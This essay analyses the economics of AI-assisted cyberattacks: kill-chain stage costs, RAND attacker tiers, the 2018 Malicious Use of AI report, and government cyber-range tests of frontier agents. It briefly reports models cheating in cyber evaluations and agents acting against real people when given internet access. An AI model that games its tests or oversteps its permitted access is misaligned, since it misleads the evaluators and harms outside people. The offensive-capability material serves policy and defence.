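# The Cambridge warning that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and more accessible

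## What a sophisticated cyberattack requires

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, or to stop it working. Most attacks are routine and have no particular target. An attacker sends the same fraudulent email to a million addresses, or scans the internet for machines that lack last month's updates. Sophisticated attacks are rarer. The attackers may spend months preparing to enter one particular network by a route its owners do not know exists, and then stay there unnoticed. The warning associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is that artificial intelligence (AI) makes sophisticated attacks cheaper, faster and available to many more people. Judging that warning requires some knowledge of what such attacks required before AI.

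A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is the code or method that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. A *threat actor* is any person, group or state that carries out attacks or intends to.

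### One attack, stage by stage

The usual model of an attack comes from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) divided an intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage. They called the sequence a "kill chain", after a military term for finding and striking a target; "attack chain" is a milder name for it. The attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt.

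*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of each stage of an attack. Ten of Google's offensive-security experts, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, looked at thirteen notorious attacks from 2010 to 2023 and estimated how many days of work each stage would take an average Google specialist without AI tools. The researchers then converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. One or two people made the initial estimates for each attack, and a criminal group in a poorer country would pay far less for the same days, so the figures are a better guide to which stages take the most work than to what any attacker spends.

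Suppose a group wants the unreleased designs of a company that makes heart pumps. It begins with *reconnaissance*, finding out who works there, what software the company runs and which suppliers connect to its network. Much of this is patient reading of public material such as conference programmes and mailing lists. The experts' average estimate for this stage was $44,800, or about a month of one person's time if the salary is yearly.

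The next stage is *weaponisation*, in which the group joins an exploit to a program that gives remote control of the victim's machine, ready to send. The rare skills are needed at this stage, because somebody has to find or buy a vulnerability, write code that uses it, and get that code past the company's security software. Weaponisation cost $206,700 on average and took about five months' work, more than a third of the labour in a typical case. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total effort. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks, and reconnaissance in seven.

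*Delivery* ($15,800) gets the package to the company, perhaps as an email attachment. This takes some writing skill, because the message has to look to one particular engineer like something a supplier would send her. *Exploitation* ($19,300) happens when she opens the attachment and the group's code runs. *Installation* ($8,300) leaves a hidden program behind so that the group keeps its access. In *command and control* ($17,300), that program contacts a server the group controls. From then on, as Hutchins and colleagues observed of the most capable intruders, the work is largely manual, with a person deciding what to try next inside the victim's network.

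The group then begins *actions on objectives*, the stage in which it moves from the engineer's computer to others, finds the designs it came for and copies them out. This stage cost $525,000 on average, but the average falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage operation in which intruders hid their code inside an update to widely used network-management software.

These proportions limit how much total labour a group can save at any single stage. If a machine did all the weaponisation, the group would still face about 64 percent of the labour in an average case. If it halved the labour of both weaponisation and reconnaissance, the total would fall by roughly 28 percent. But for a group that could not manage weaponisation at all, help with that stage may decide whether there is an attack.

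### What makes an attack sophisticated

In *Common Cyber Attacks* (2015), CESG, then the information-security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, distinguished between "commodity" and "bespoke" capabilities. Anyone can download commodity tools from the internet, and these tools look for flaws that are already public. Bespoke tools are built for a particular purpose. Even very capable attackers tend to try commodity tools first, because organisations so often neglect basic security. Amateurs can also make some progress without much skill. Experts at the research organisation RAND who were consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, or deceive staff.

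An attacker needs something better when the target has done the basics well. The classic choice is a zero-day, because installing updates promptly does not protect against it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained rare data on more than 200 such flaws. The average life of a flaw was 6.9 years, and the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Three weeks of work does not explain the prices, which CESG put at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Ablon and Bogart attributed most of the price to scarcity and the exploit's value to its buyer. If they are right, cheaper labour alone would not lower the price of a zero-day much, but a large increase in the number of people or machines able to find one might.

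The exploit also has to be reliable. Code that works on its developer's machine may fail on a slightly different version of the same software, and a failure can alert the victim. Rodriguez and colleagues listed reliability among the bottlenecks of zero-day attacks, along with keeping the flaw secret and attacking before a fix appears.

Sophisticated attackers also have to stay hidden. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases it handled in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Even that is probably too low for the best operations, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually found. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, reports that advanced, persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years.

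Custom tools help attackers hide, but building new ones for each victim used to cost too much, so attackers reused them. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that a defender who recognises the remote-control program or the server from an earlier attempt can block an intrusion even if it uses a zero-day. Much of computer defence relies on this reuse, and it would weaken if new tools became cheap to write.

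### Who could mount one

RAND's researchers sort attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
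| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The levels are thresholds along a continuum, and the heart-pump theft could be at level 3 or 4 depending on how well the company defends itself. The levels differ in more than money. A level 4 operation also has vast infrastructure already in place and the backing of a state that can provide legal cover and intercept communications. Of the 38 ways to steal an AI model that RAND examined in 2024, eight were probably infeasible for anyone below level 4.

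Maintaining a stock of exploits is another obstacle, because exploits stop working as software makers find and fix the flaws they rely on. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five working cyber weapons would cost the US Marine Corps between $125 million and $375 million over five years. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, even if none is used. Military procurement is expensive and a criminal gang would manage with less, but few gangs could afford even a tenth of that each year.

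RAND notes that a state that has already paid for its exploits, servers and staff can mount another attack for comparatively little. The price of a single attack therefore understates what a newcomer would have to spend. This also suggests that a technology that made it cheaper to build a capability from nothing would matter more to newcomers than to states that already have one.

### Where AI comes in

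The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can write code as readily as letters. Criminals and state-linked groups already use them in cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but they have no such control over other people's copies of an open-weight model.

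*Uplift* is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools available without it. A model that only repeats what search engines and commodity hacking tools already offer gives no uplift. Researchers test for uplift by comparing how people perform with and without a model's help. They also test models directly, on isolated puzzles or on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence skills. A range is more like a real attack because the attacker has to find a way from one machine to the next.

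How much an AI helps an attacker depends largely on whether it gives advice or does the work itself. A model that only advises can explain an error message or draft the email to the engineer, but a person still has to understand the answer, type the commands and notice when something has gone wrong. An *AI agent* is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. In the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran, a program gave the model a goal, then executed each command the model produced and returned the result, for up to 30 cycles with no human in between. An adviser can save a person much learning and some hours, but a good enough agent can replace that person, and its owner can run many copies at once.

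Saying that AI makes attacks "easier" conflates three claims: that an attack costs less, that it takes less time, and that more people can mount one. Each can be true without the others. Suppose the heart-pump theft used to take five specialists four months and cost $400,000.

- **Only the cost falls.** The group gives its routine programming to a model and dismisses two specialists, which brings the bill down to $250,000. The other three still need four months, much of it spent waiting for the right employee to open the right message, and nobody without their training could direct the work.
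- **Only the time falls.** The group keeps all five and rents enough computing power for hundreds of agents to hunt for a vulnerability at once. It finishes in three weeks. The computing bill swallows what it saved in wages, and it still takes five specialists to tell the agents' real discoveries from the false ones.
- **Only access widens.** A former salesman with a grudge, an inheritance and no training has an agent take him through every stage. With false starts he spends $400,000 and four months, exactly what the specialists would have needed, but he could not have done it before.

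For the salesman, the price arguably did fall, since he would otherwise have had to find and hire five criminals willing to trust a stranger. Cases like his are why cost and access are so often confused. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI may cut the cost of the stages that used to demand time and expertise, and so lower the barrier to entry. They do distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which raises speed and scale. Lower cost widens access if expense was what kept people out. But if they lacked skill that the AI does not supply, or infrastructure, or the protection of a state, it mainly benefits those who could already attack.

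## What the Cambridge researchers warned

The Cambridge warning is that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper, faster and more accessible. Its supposed source is a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but searches have found neither the report nor any press coverage of it. If the report exists, its title, authors, evidence and recommendations are unknown.

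CSER researchers co-wrote an earlier report with a very similar argument. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 26 authors in all, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. CNN (2018) opened its story on the report by naming rogue states, criminals and terrorists as groups that might misuse the technology. The report cannot substitute for the missing 2026 document, because it came out four months before OpenAI described its first GPT model and years before a chatbot could write usable code. But its reasoning is explicit enough to check step by step, and any later version of the warning would need most of the same steps.

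### The Centre and its 2018 report

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012, according to Physics Today (2026). CSER aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, according to its *About us* page, and computer security is only a small part of that. In May 2026, for example, the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news page carried a warning from CSER's new director, S.M. Amadae, about a nuclear arms race.

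Hacking fits the Centre's concerns. Rees told Physics Today that his worst nightmares are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks. He pointed out that other countries can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, whereas a lone person in a laboratory could make a pathogen. The 2018 argument about cyberattacks is similarly that an ability that once required a large organisation passes to a few people whom nobody is watching. Because the Centre exists to prevent catastrophes, it concentrates on what could go wrong, so its work is more useful for understanding how a danger might arise than for estimating how often it will.

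The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, according to Silicon UK. The University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, lists the contributing organisations, which included CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think-tank). The hundred-page report covers digital, physical and political security, so it discusses hijacked drones and fake videos as well as cyberattacks.

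Brundage and colleagues reasoned from published demonstrations and ran no experiments of their own. They wrote that they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but that victims may not gather the evidence that would reveal one. For expert opinion, they cited a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

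### From skilled labour to cheaper attacks

The argument starts from two properties of AI systems. A system is *efficient* if, once trained and deployed, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could. It is *scalable* if extra computing power or extra copies of the system would let it complete the task many more times. Face recognition has both properties. A guard can watch only a few screens, but one program can process footage from every camera in a city if somebody pays for the computers. Brundage and colleagues added that AI spreads easily. Powerful hardware may be expensive, but researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks of publication.

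They concluded from these properties that an attack costs less if AI does some of the skilled work. As the tools spread, more people can afford to attack. People who could already attack can do so more often, because the tools are scalable. It also becomes worthwhile to attack victims who were not worth the trouble before.

Their example was *spear phishing*, in which the attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular person. The attacker has to pick a promising victim, study that person's friends and colleagues, and write a message the victim will believe. They argued that if software took over part of this work, more people could do it, perhaps even without speaking the victim's language. They thought a similar argument would apply to most kinds of cyberattack.

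That last extension needs more support than they gave it. Spear phishing suits the argument unusually well because it is mostly reading and writing, there are millions of possible victims, and the sender loses almost nothing when a message fails. Few of the other stages in the theft of the heart-pump designs share these features.

In 2018 there was also little evidence that software could do the harder work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two years earlier the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held a contest in which programs found and patched software flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a hacking competition against human teams and came last. The evidence was stronger for phishing, another kind of skilled labour. John Seymour and Philip Tully had built a program that read people's Twitter posts and sent each of them a tailored message with a link, which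 many of them clicked. The gap between the two has since narrowed a great deal, judging by *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026 by the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency.

Miles Brundage, the lead author, said in the university's announcement that AI might matter even where it is worse than a person, because "subhuman" abilities can still be "much more scalable than human labour". Suppose a fraudster spends an hour on each message and fools one recipient in five. He would fool 40 people in 200 hours, while a program that fools only one in fifty but writes 10,000 messages overnight would fool 200.

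This works only if failures do the attacker little harm. Suppose a program has a 2 percent chance of getting into the heart-pump company at each attempt. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a hundred of them give it a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But if each failure has a one-in-ten chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out for good, the program's chance of ever getting in is about 17 percent, even with unlimited attempts. The formula is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*), where *p* is the chance of success at each attempt and *a* is the chance that a failure raises the alarm. Mediocre automation therefore helps attackers who want any victim much more than those who want a particular one, and most sophisticated attacks are aimed at a particular victim.

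Even when the software is good enough, the savings on an attack depend on how much of its cost was skilled labour. The figures from Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this share is large, but attackers still have to pay for servers, stolen credentials and help with laundering the proceeds.

It also matters who pays to develop the AI. If a gang spends $20 of labour on each tailored message, a system that costs $50,000 to build and nothing to run pays for itself only after 2,500 messages. An attacker in 2018 would have had to build or adapt such a system, which favoured large gangs over newcomers. General-purpose models changed this because their developers had already paid for the training and sold access to anyone. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to spread through published research and copied software. They did not foresee that a beginner would be able to rent a general-purpose system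 by the month, which strengthens their argument that AI would let more people carry out attacks.

### More attackers, more attacks and more targets

Cheaper attacks would lead to more attackers only if expense had been the obstacle. The 2018 report groups criminals, terrorists and states together in making this argument, although their obstacles differ, and some criminals may earn enough from simple fraud to have no interest in anything harder. Recent evidence also supports caution about the prediction for criminals. One of the researchers behind the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* said that criminals were experimenting with AI tools but did not seem to be getting real benefits from them.

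Brundage and colleagues also thought AI might make people more *willing* to attack. Many crimes require the criminal to face the victim or be physically present, and automation can remove both the risk of being recognized and the discomfort. This argument is persuasive for assassination by drone but adds less for hacking, which people already do from other countries against victims they never meet. Ransomware gangs do sometimes negotiate with their victims, though Brundage and colleagues anticipated that criminals would automate those conversations too.

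The claim that existing attackers will strike more often is easier to defend, since they already have the motive and the infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but doubted that it would fundamentally change their goals. Those goals can also limit the number of attacks. An intelligence service that wants the designs of one heart pump only needs to steal them once. It may then use its spare capacity against other companies, or decide that more intrusions aren't worth the added risk of exposure. Criminals whose income depends on carrying out many attacks have less reason to stop.

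As for the targets, a simple inequality captures the reasoning. An attack is worth attempting for money if

*pV* > *c* + *r*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success would bring in, *c* is the cost of the attempt and *r* is the expected cost of being caught. Suppose the chance of success is one in ten, an attempt costs $20,000, and the risk of arrest is equivalent to a loss of $3,000. The attacker should then ignore anyone who would yield less than $230,000. If AI cuts the cost of the attempt to $2,000, the threshold drops to $50,000, and a great many small firms, schools and clinics come into range. They are also the organisations least likely to employ anyone who could stop the attack.

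Even if an attack cost nothing, the threshold would still be $30,000, because the risk of arrest has not changed. The point about anonymity matters here, since a technology that also made attackers harder to identify would reduce *r*. Defenders can reduce *p*. If they used AI well enough to halve the attacker's chances, the threshold in the $2,000 case would rise to $100,000, still less than half the original threshold.

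The *offence–defence balance* is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, and over what period. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they had analysed its long-term outcome without conclusively settling it. They described the attacks to expect soon if adequate defences did not appear, a condition that headlines about an alarm from Cambridge tended to omit. They noted that scale can help defenders too. A large email provider sees fraudulent messages sent to millions of people, and every customer benefits from the filter it builds.

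The 2018 report also covers speed in less depth than cost or access. "More often" refers to how many attacks a group can carry out in a year, and a group could double that number by running two attacks at once without finishing either one sooner. The report's definition of efficiency includes completing a task more quickly, but the report doesn't work out how much sooner a whole attack would finish or whether defenders would have less time to respond. A warning in 2026 that attacks are getting faster therefore needs other evidence.

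### New threats, and changes in the old ones

Brundage and colleagues expected familiar attacks to expand, new kinds of attack to appear, and the typical attack to change.

Some of the new attacks would use AI to do what people cannot. Speech synthesis, for example, can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to fool the stranger's colleagues, which few people can do. AI could also improve malware that targets computers with no outside connection. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, could receive no instructions once it had infected such machines, so its makers had to decide everything in advance. A program that could make some decisions itself could adapt to what it found there. This is one of the few places where the report deals with the most sophisticated operations, and the beneficiaries would be states, at least at first, because nobody else has had much use for malware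 like Stuxnet.

Other new attacks would target AI systems themselves. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a model misreads it, such as a stop sign with small changes that a human driver would overlook. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model learns from. If thousands of vehicles or robots run the same model, one attack could make them all fail at once. Such attacks add new risks, but they do not support the claim that sophisticated attacks are getting cheaper.

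Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. The first two changes are linked. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring their attacks to a few, because a tailored email is more convincing than a mass email but takes longer to write. Automation would ease that trade-off. If the prediction is right, the distinction between routine and sophisticated attacks will blur, because attackers could put the care once reserved for ministers or executives into an attack on anyone.

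The prediction about attribution is less well supported. The report's clearest example is a killer who sends an autonomous weapon instead of going in person, but hackers could already attack remotely. The reuse of tools that Hutchins and colleagues described is a better argument for the prediction, because investigators also rely on familiar code and servers to link an intrusion to a known group. Cheap new tools would make that evidence scarcer, although a group's choice of victims and its working hours may still identify it.

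### Two imagined attacks and a five-year horizon

Brundage and colleagues illustrated these risks with short fictional scenarios. In one, a woman called Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees against hacking. While logged in to the robot's control console, she opens a brochure for a model train set she saw advertised online. The advertisement was aimed only at her, because an AI system had worked out from her public profiles that she liked model trains. The brochure carries malware that steals her username and password.

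In the 2018 report's near-future scenario, the AI studies Jackie and finds her weakness, then passes the job to a human freelancer, who makes the infected brochure. In terms of the attack chain, software does the reconnaissance, but a skilled person still does the weaponisation, which is the more expensive of the two stages.

In a second scenario, the researchers removed the person. A crime syndicate automates *fuzzing*, an old technique that feeds a program vast numbers of odd inputs to see which make it fail. Its neural networks learn which inputs are likely to expose a vulnerability, and the syndicate uses the results to keep producing new exploits. The malware spreads around the world and holds people's data to ransom. It is particularly effective against out-of-date phones and computers. That makes the scenario a slightly weaker warning about sophistication, since old, public exploits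 already work on many of those machines. A syndicate whose exploits worked just as well on fully updated systems would be more worrying.

Accounts of the report gave different time frames for its warnings. Insurance Journal (2018) described its subject as plausible developments within five years. According to BusinessGhana's *AI ripe for exploitation experts warn*, Shahar Avin of CSER told the BBC that the report dealt with AI that already existed or was likely to be available within five years. The university's announcement referred to the coming decade, and in it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, spoke of the next five to ten years. The five-year horizon ended in February 2023 and the ten-year one lasts until 2028, so how accurate the forecast looks depends on which one a reader uses.

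By the earlier date, when ChatGPT was three months old, the predictions had a mixed record. Voice impersonation had arrived on time. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that fraudsters had apparently used software to mimic a chief executive's voice and obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. Automated hacking on the scale of the syndicate's had not appeared in public. But Brundage and colleagues had predicted which technologies would be available, and a technology can exist for some time before criminals use it. If the prediction is read as covering ten years, the "major step change" that the National Cyber Security Centre announced in December 2026 falls within the period.

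The researchers were less accurate about which kind of AI would matter. The BBC's account describes reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, as particularly worrying because it could reach superhuman ability without human examples. Programs had recently mastered the board game Go this way. The models that now write exploits learned first from a huge amount of human text and code, and then through reinforcement learning. The mistake hardly weakens the researchers' argument, which requires only that some AI system can do skilled work cheaply. But it suggests that they were right about the economics for reasons that had little to do with foreseeing the technology.

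### What the report recommended

The university's announcement sets out four recommendations. Policymakers and technical researchers should work together to understand and prepare for malicious uses of AI. AI researchers and engineers should treat their field as *dual-use*, meaning their work can serve both good and harmful ends, and act before misuse happens. The field should borrow practices from disciplines with longer experience of such problems, such as computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

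These recommendations are hard to disagree with, partly because they are so general. They set no deadlines and name no agency to act, and it would be hard to establish today whether anyone had followed them. The priorities for further research were more specific. Brundage and colleagues wanted to import two practices from computer security. One was *red teaming*, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the other was the use of confidential procedures for reporting flaws in AI systems to their makers. They also proposed studying *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. If defenders could prove that important programs lacked whole classes of vulnerability, attackers would gain much less from cheap labour for finding those vulnerabilities.

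Academic AI researchers were used to publishing everything. In their most contentious proposal, Brundage and colleagues asked whether some work should first go through a risk assessment that would determine how much to release. A year later OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2, holding back the full version because of possible malicious uses and then releasing it in stages over nine months.

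They also suggested central access, in which customers use a system over the internet without ever obtaining a copy. The public now uses most frontier models this way. The proposal directly addresses the argument's step from cheap tools to many attackers, because developers can offer software widely while keeping control of it. Its weakness is that every capable developer has to take part, and those who publish open-weight models do not.

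## Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that AI would make attacks cheaper, but had no prices for attacks that used it. Researchers now publish such prices, usually for a single attempt by an AI agent. If attempts often fail, each successful attack can cost much more than a single attempt.

### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The earlier inequality was *pV* > *c* + *r*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *p* is its chance of success. Tests of AI models cannot measure *r*, the risk of arrest. Leaving it out gives a break-even value per victim of *c*/*p*, which is a little too low. If attempts are independent, *c*/*p* is also the average cost per success, because the attacker makes 1/*p* attempts on average for each success and pays for all of them.

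Suppose a gang steals companies' files and demands money not to publish them. Each attempt takes $4,500 of skilled labour and $500 of other expenses, such as a stolen password and a rented server. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, the break-even value is $5,000 / 0.05, or $100,000. If a model then does the labour for $100, an attempt costs $600 and the break-even value falls to $12,000. A dental practice that could pay $30,000 becomes a profitable target. Even if the model were free, the other expenses would keep the break-even value at $10,000.

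These numbers leave out the gang's fixed costs. Suppose it spends $120,000 a year on a negotiator, a money launderer's retainer and servers that the police cannot easily trace. The table spreads that sum over the year's attempts and keeps the success rate at one in twenty.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Cost per attempt | Share of fixed costs | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang without AI | 200 | $5,000 | $600 | $112,000 |
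| Gang with AI | 200 | $600 | $600 | $24,000 |
| Gang with AI, attacking more often | 2,000 | $600 | $60 | $13,200 |
| Newcomer with AI | 10 | $600 | $12,000 | $252,000 |

The newcomer rents the same model at the same price but needs victims more than twice as valuable as those the gang needed without AI. A gang that has already paid its fixed costs can ignore them when it picks its next victim, so anyone worth more than $12,000 is valuable enough to attack.

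### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the most useful measurements of *c* and *p*. In its cyber range The Last Ones, an agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to steal credentials, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do without seeing their source code. It has the tools of Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes many hacking programs, and can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers charge for.

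The simulated network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Press reports of AISI's March 2026 results gave a consistent figure of £65 per attempt.

Those reports also said that the best model completed about 16 of the 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms that figure as the average for Opus 4.6, but no Opus run finished all 32. An intruder who stops halfway has no data to sell, so at that point $85 paid for a failed attack.

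In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model then succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which it did in three of ten attempts.

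Suppose a run with Mythos Preview cost $400. Going from three successes in ten to six would cut the cost per success from about $1,330 to $670, although the price of a run had not changed. Whether that is cheap depends on whom the model replaces. A specialist on the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed earns about $250 an hour, so 20 hours of that person's work would cost $5,000. A hacker willing to work for $25 an hour would cost $500, slightly less than the model. (Both sums assume that the person never fails.)

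The range also made success easier than it would be in many real companies. Nobody was watching the network, and a model was not penalised for setting off alerts. It also started inside the network, so the cost of a run excludes the cost of getting in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that somebody had already gained access to. That is still worrying, given how often organisations neglect basic security.

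### Zero Energy

AISI's early ranges were weak, so it built harder ones. One of these, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, much like the heart-pump maker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

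OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some accounts cite $50, which is the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

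When almost every attempt succeeds, the cost per success is close to the cost per attempt. Twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, the cost per success would only rise from $168 to about $215.

The median run took 15.4 hours with the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours with the older one. Both work out to between $10 and $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper because it finished sooner. This suggests that the cost of an attack can fall quickly even if computing gets no cheaper.

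Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes Zero Energy's limitations. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The range had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The $168 is therefore roughly the cost of getting from a foothold to the target on a well-configured network that no security team is monitoring.

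AISI replies that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Some conditions did put the models at a disadvantage. For example, they had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI had allowed internet access in an earlier test for that reason, but some agents then took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests after that incident and tightened its controls on internet access.

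The lack of a security team is a harder objection to answer, because a team could reduce *p* by an amount that can't be measured on Zero Energy. If it cut the success rate to one in ten, the cost per success would be $1,680. At one in a hundred it would be $16,800, which is still much less than the cost of the human labour in the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues priced. Many attackers could therefore still afford to run the model. But an attacker who wants one company's designs may not get a hundred attempts before a failure alerts the company.

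Evaluations can also overcount successes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches its goal through a fault in the test environment, an attacker could not repeat that success on a real network. Unless testers detect and discard such runs, the measured *p* will be too high and the cost per success too low.

### How much work the same budget buys

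AISI's estimate of how quickly capability doubles comes from a separate set of shorter, self-contained tasks. Human experts were timed completing more than a third of these, and experts estimated how long the others would take. Researchers then calculate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert work. The researchers fit an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time, which gives the doubling time.

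In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. An open letter from the British government to business leaders, quoted in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, gave the new rate as "every 4 months", somewhat faster than AISI's figure. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and, using a 50 percent success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

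These estimates bear on cost because AISI gave every model the same allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task. The amount of expert work that a fixed number of tokens can replace has therefore been doubling every 4.7 months. If the price of a token stayed the same, the cost of replacing an hour of an expert's work would halve over the same period.

However, token prices differ greatly between models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the cheapest model per attempt on The Last Ones, at $1.19 for a full-length run, but it fell well short of completing the attack.

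The doubling time depends little on which models the researchers include. When they left out any one model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure its limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI has since said it sees no evidence of the acceleration slowing.

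### The cost of finding vulnerabilities

If zero-days are expensive mainly because they are scarce, as Ablon and Bogart argued, AI could lower their price by finding new ones cheaply. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave an early sign of what finding them might cost. In the August 2025 final, teams entered AI systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA. But the contest was for defenders, and the systems did not have to turn these flaws into attacks that would work against a protected machine.

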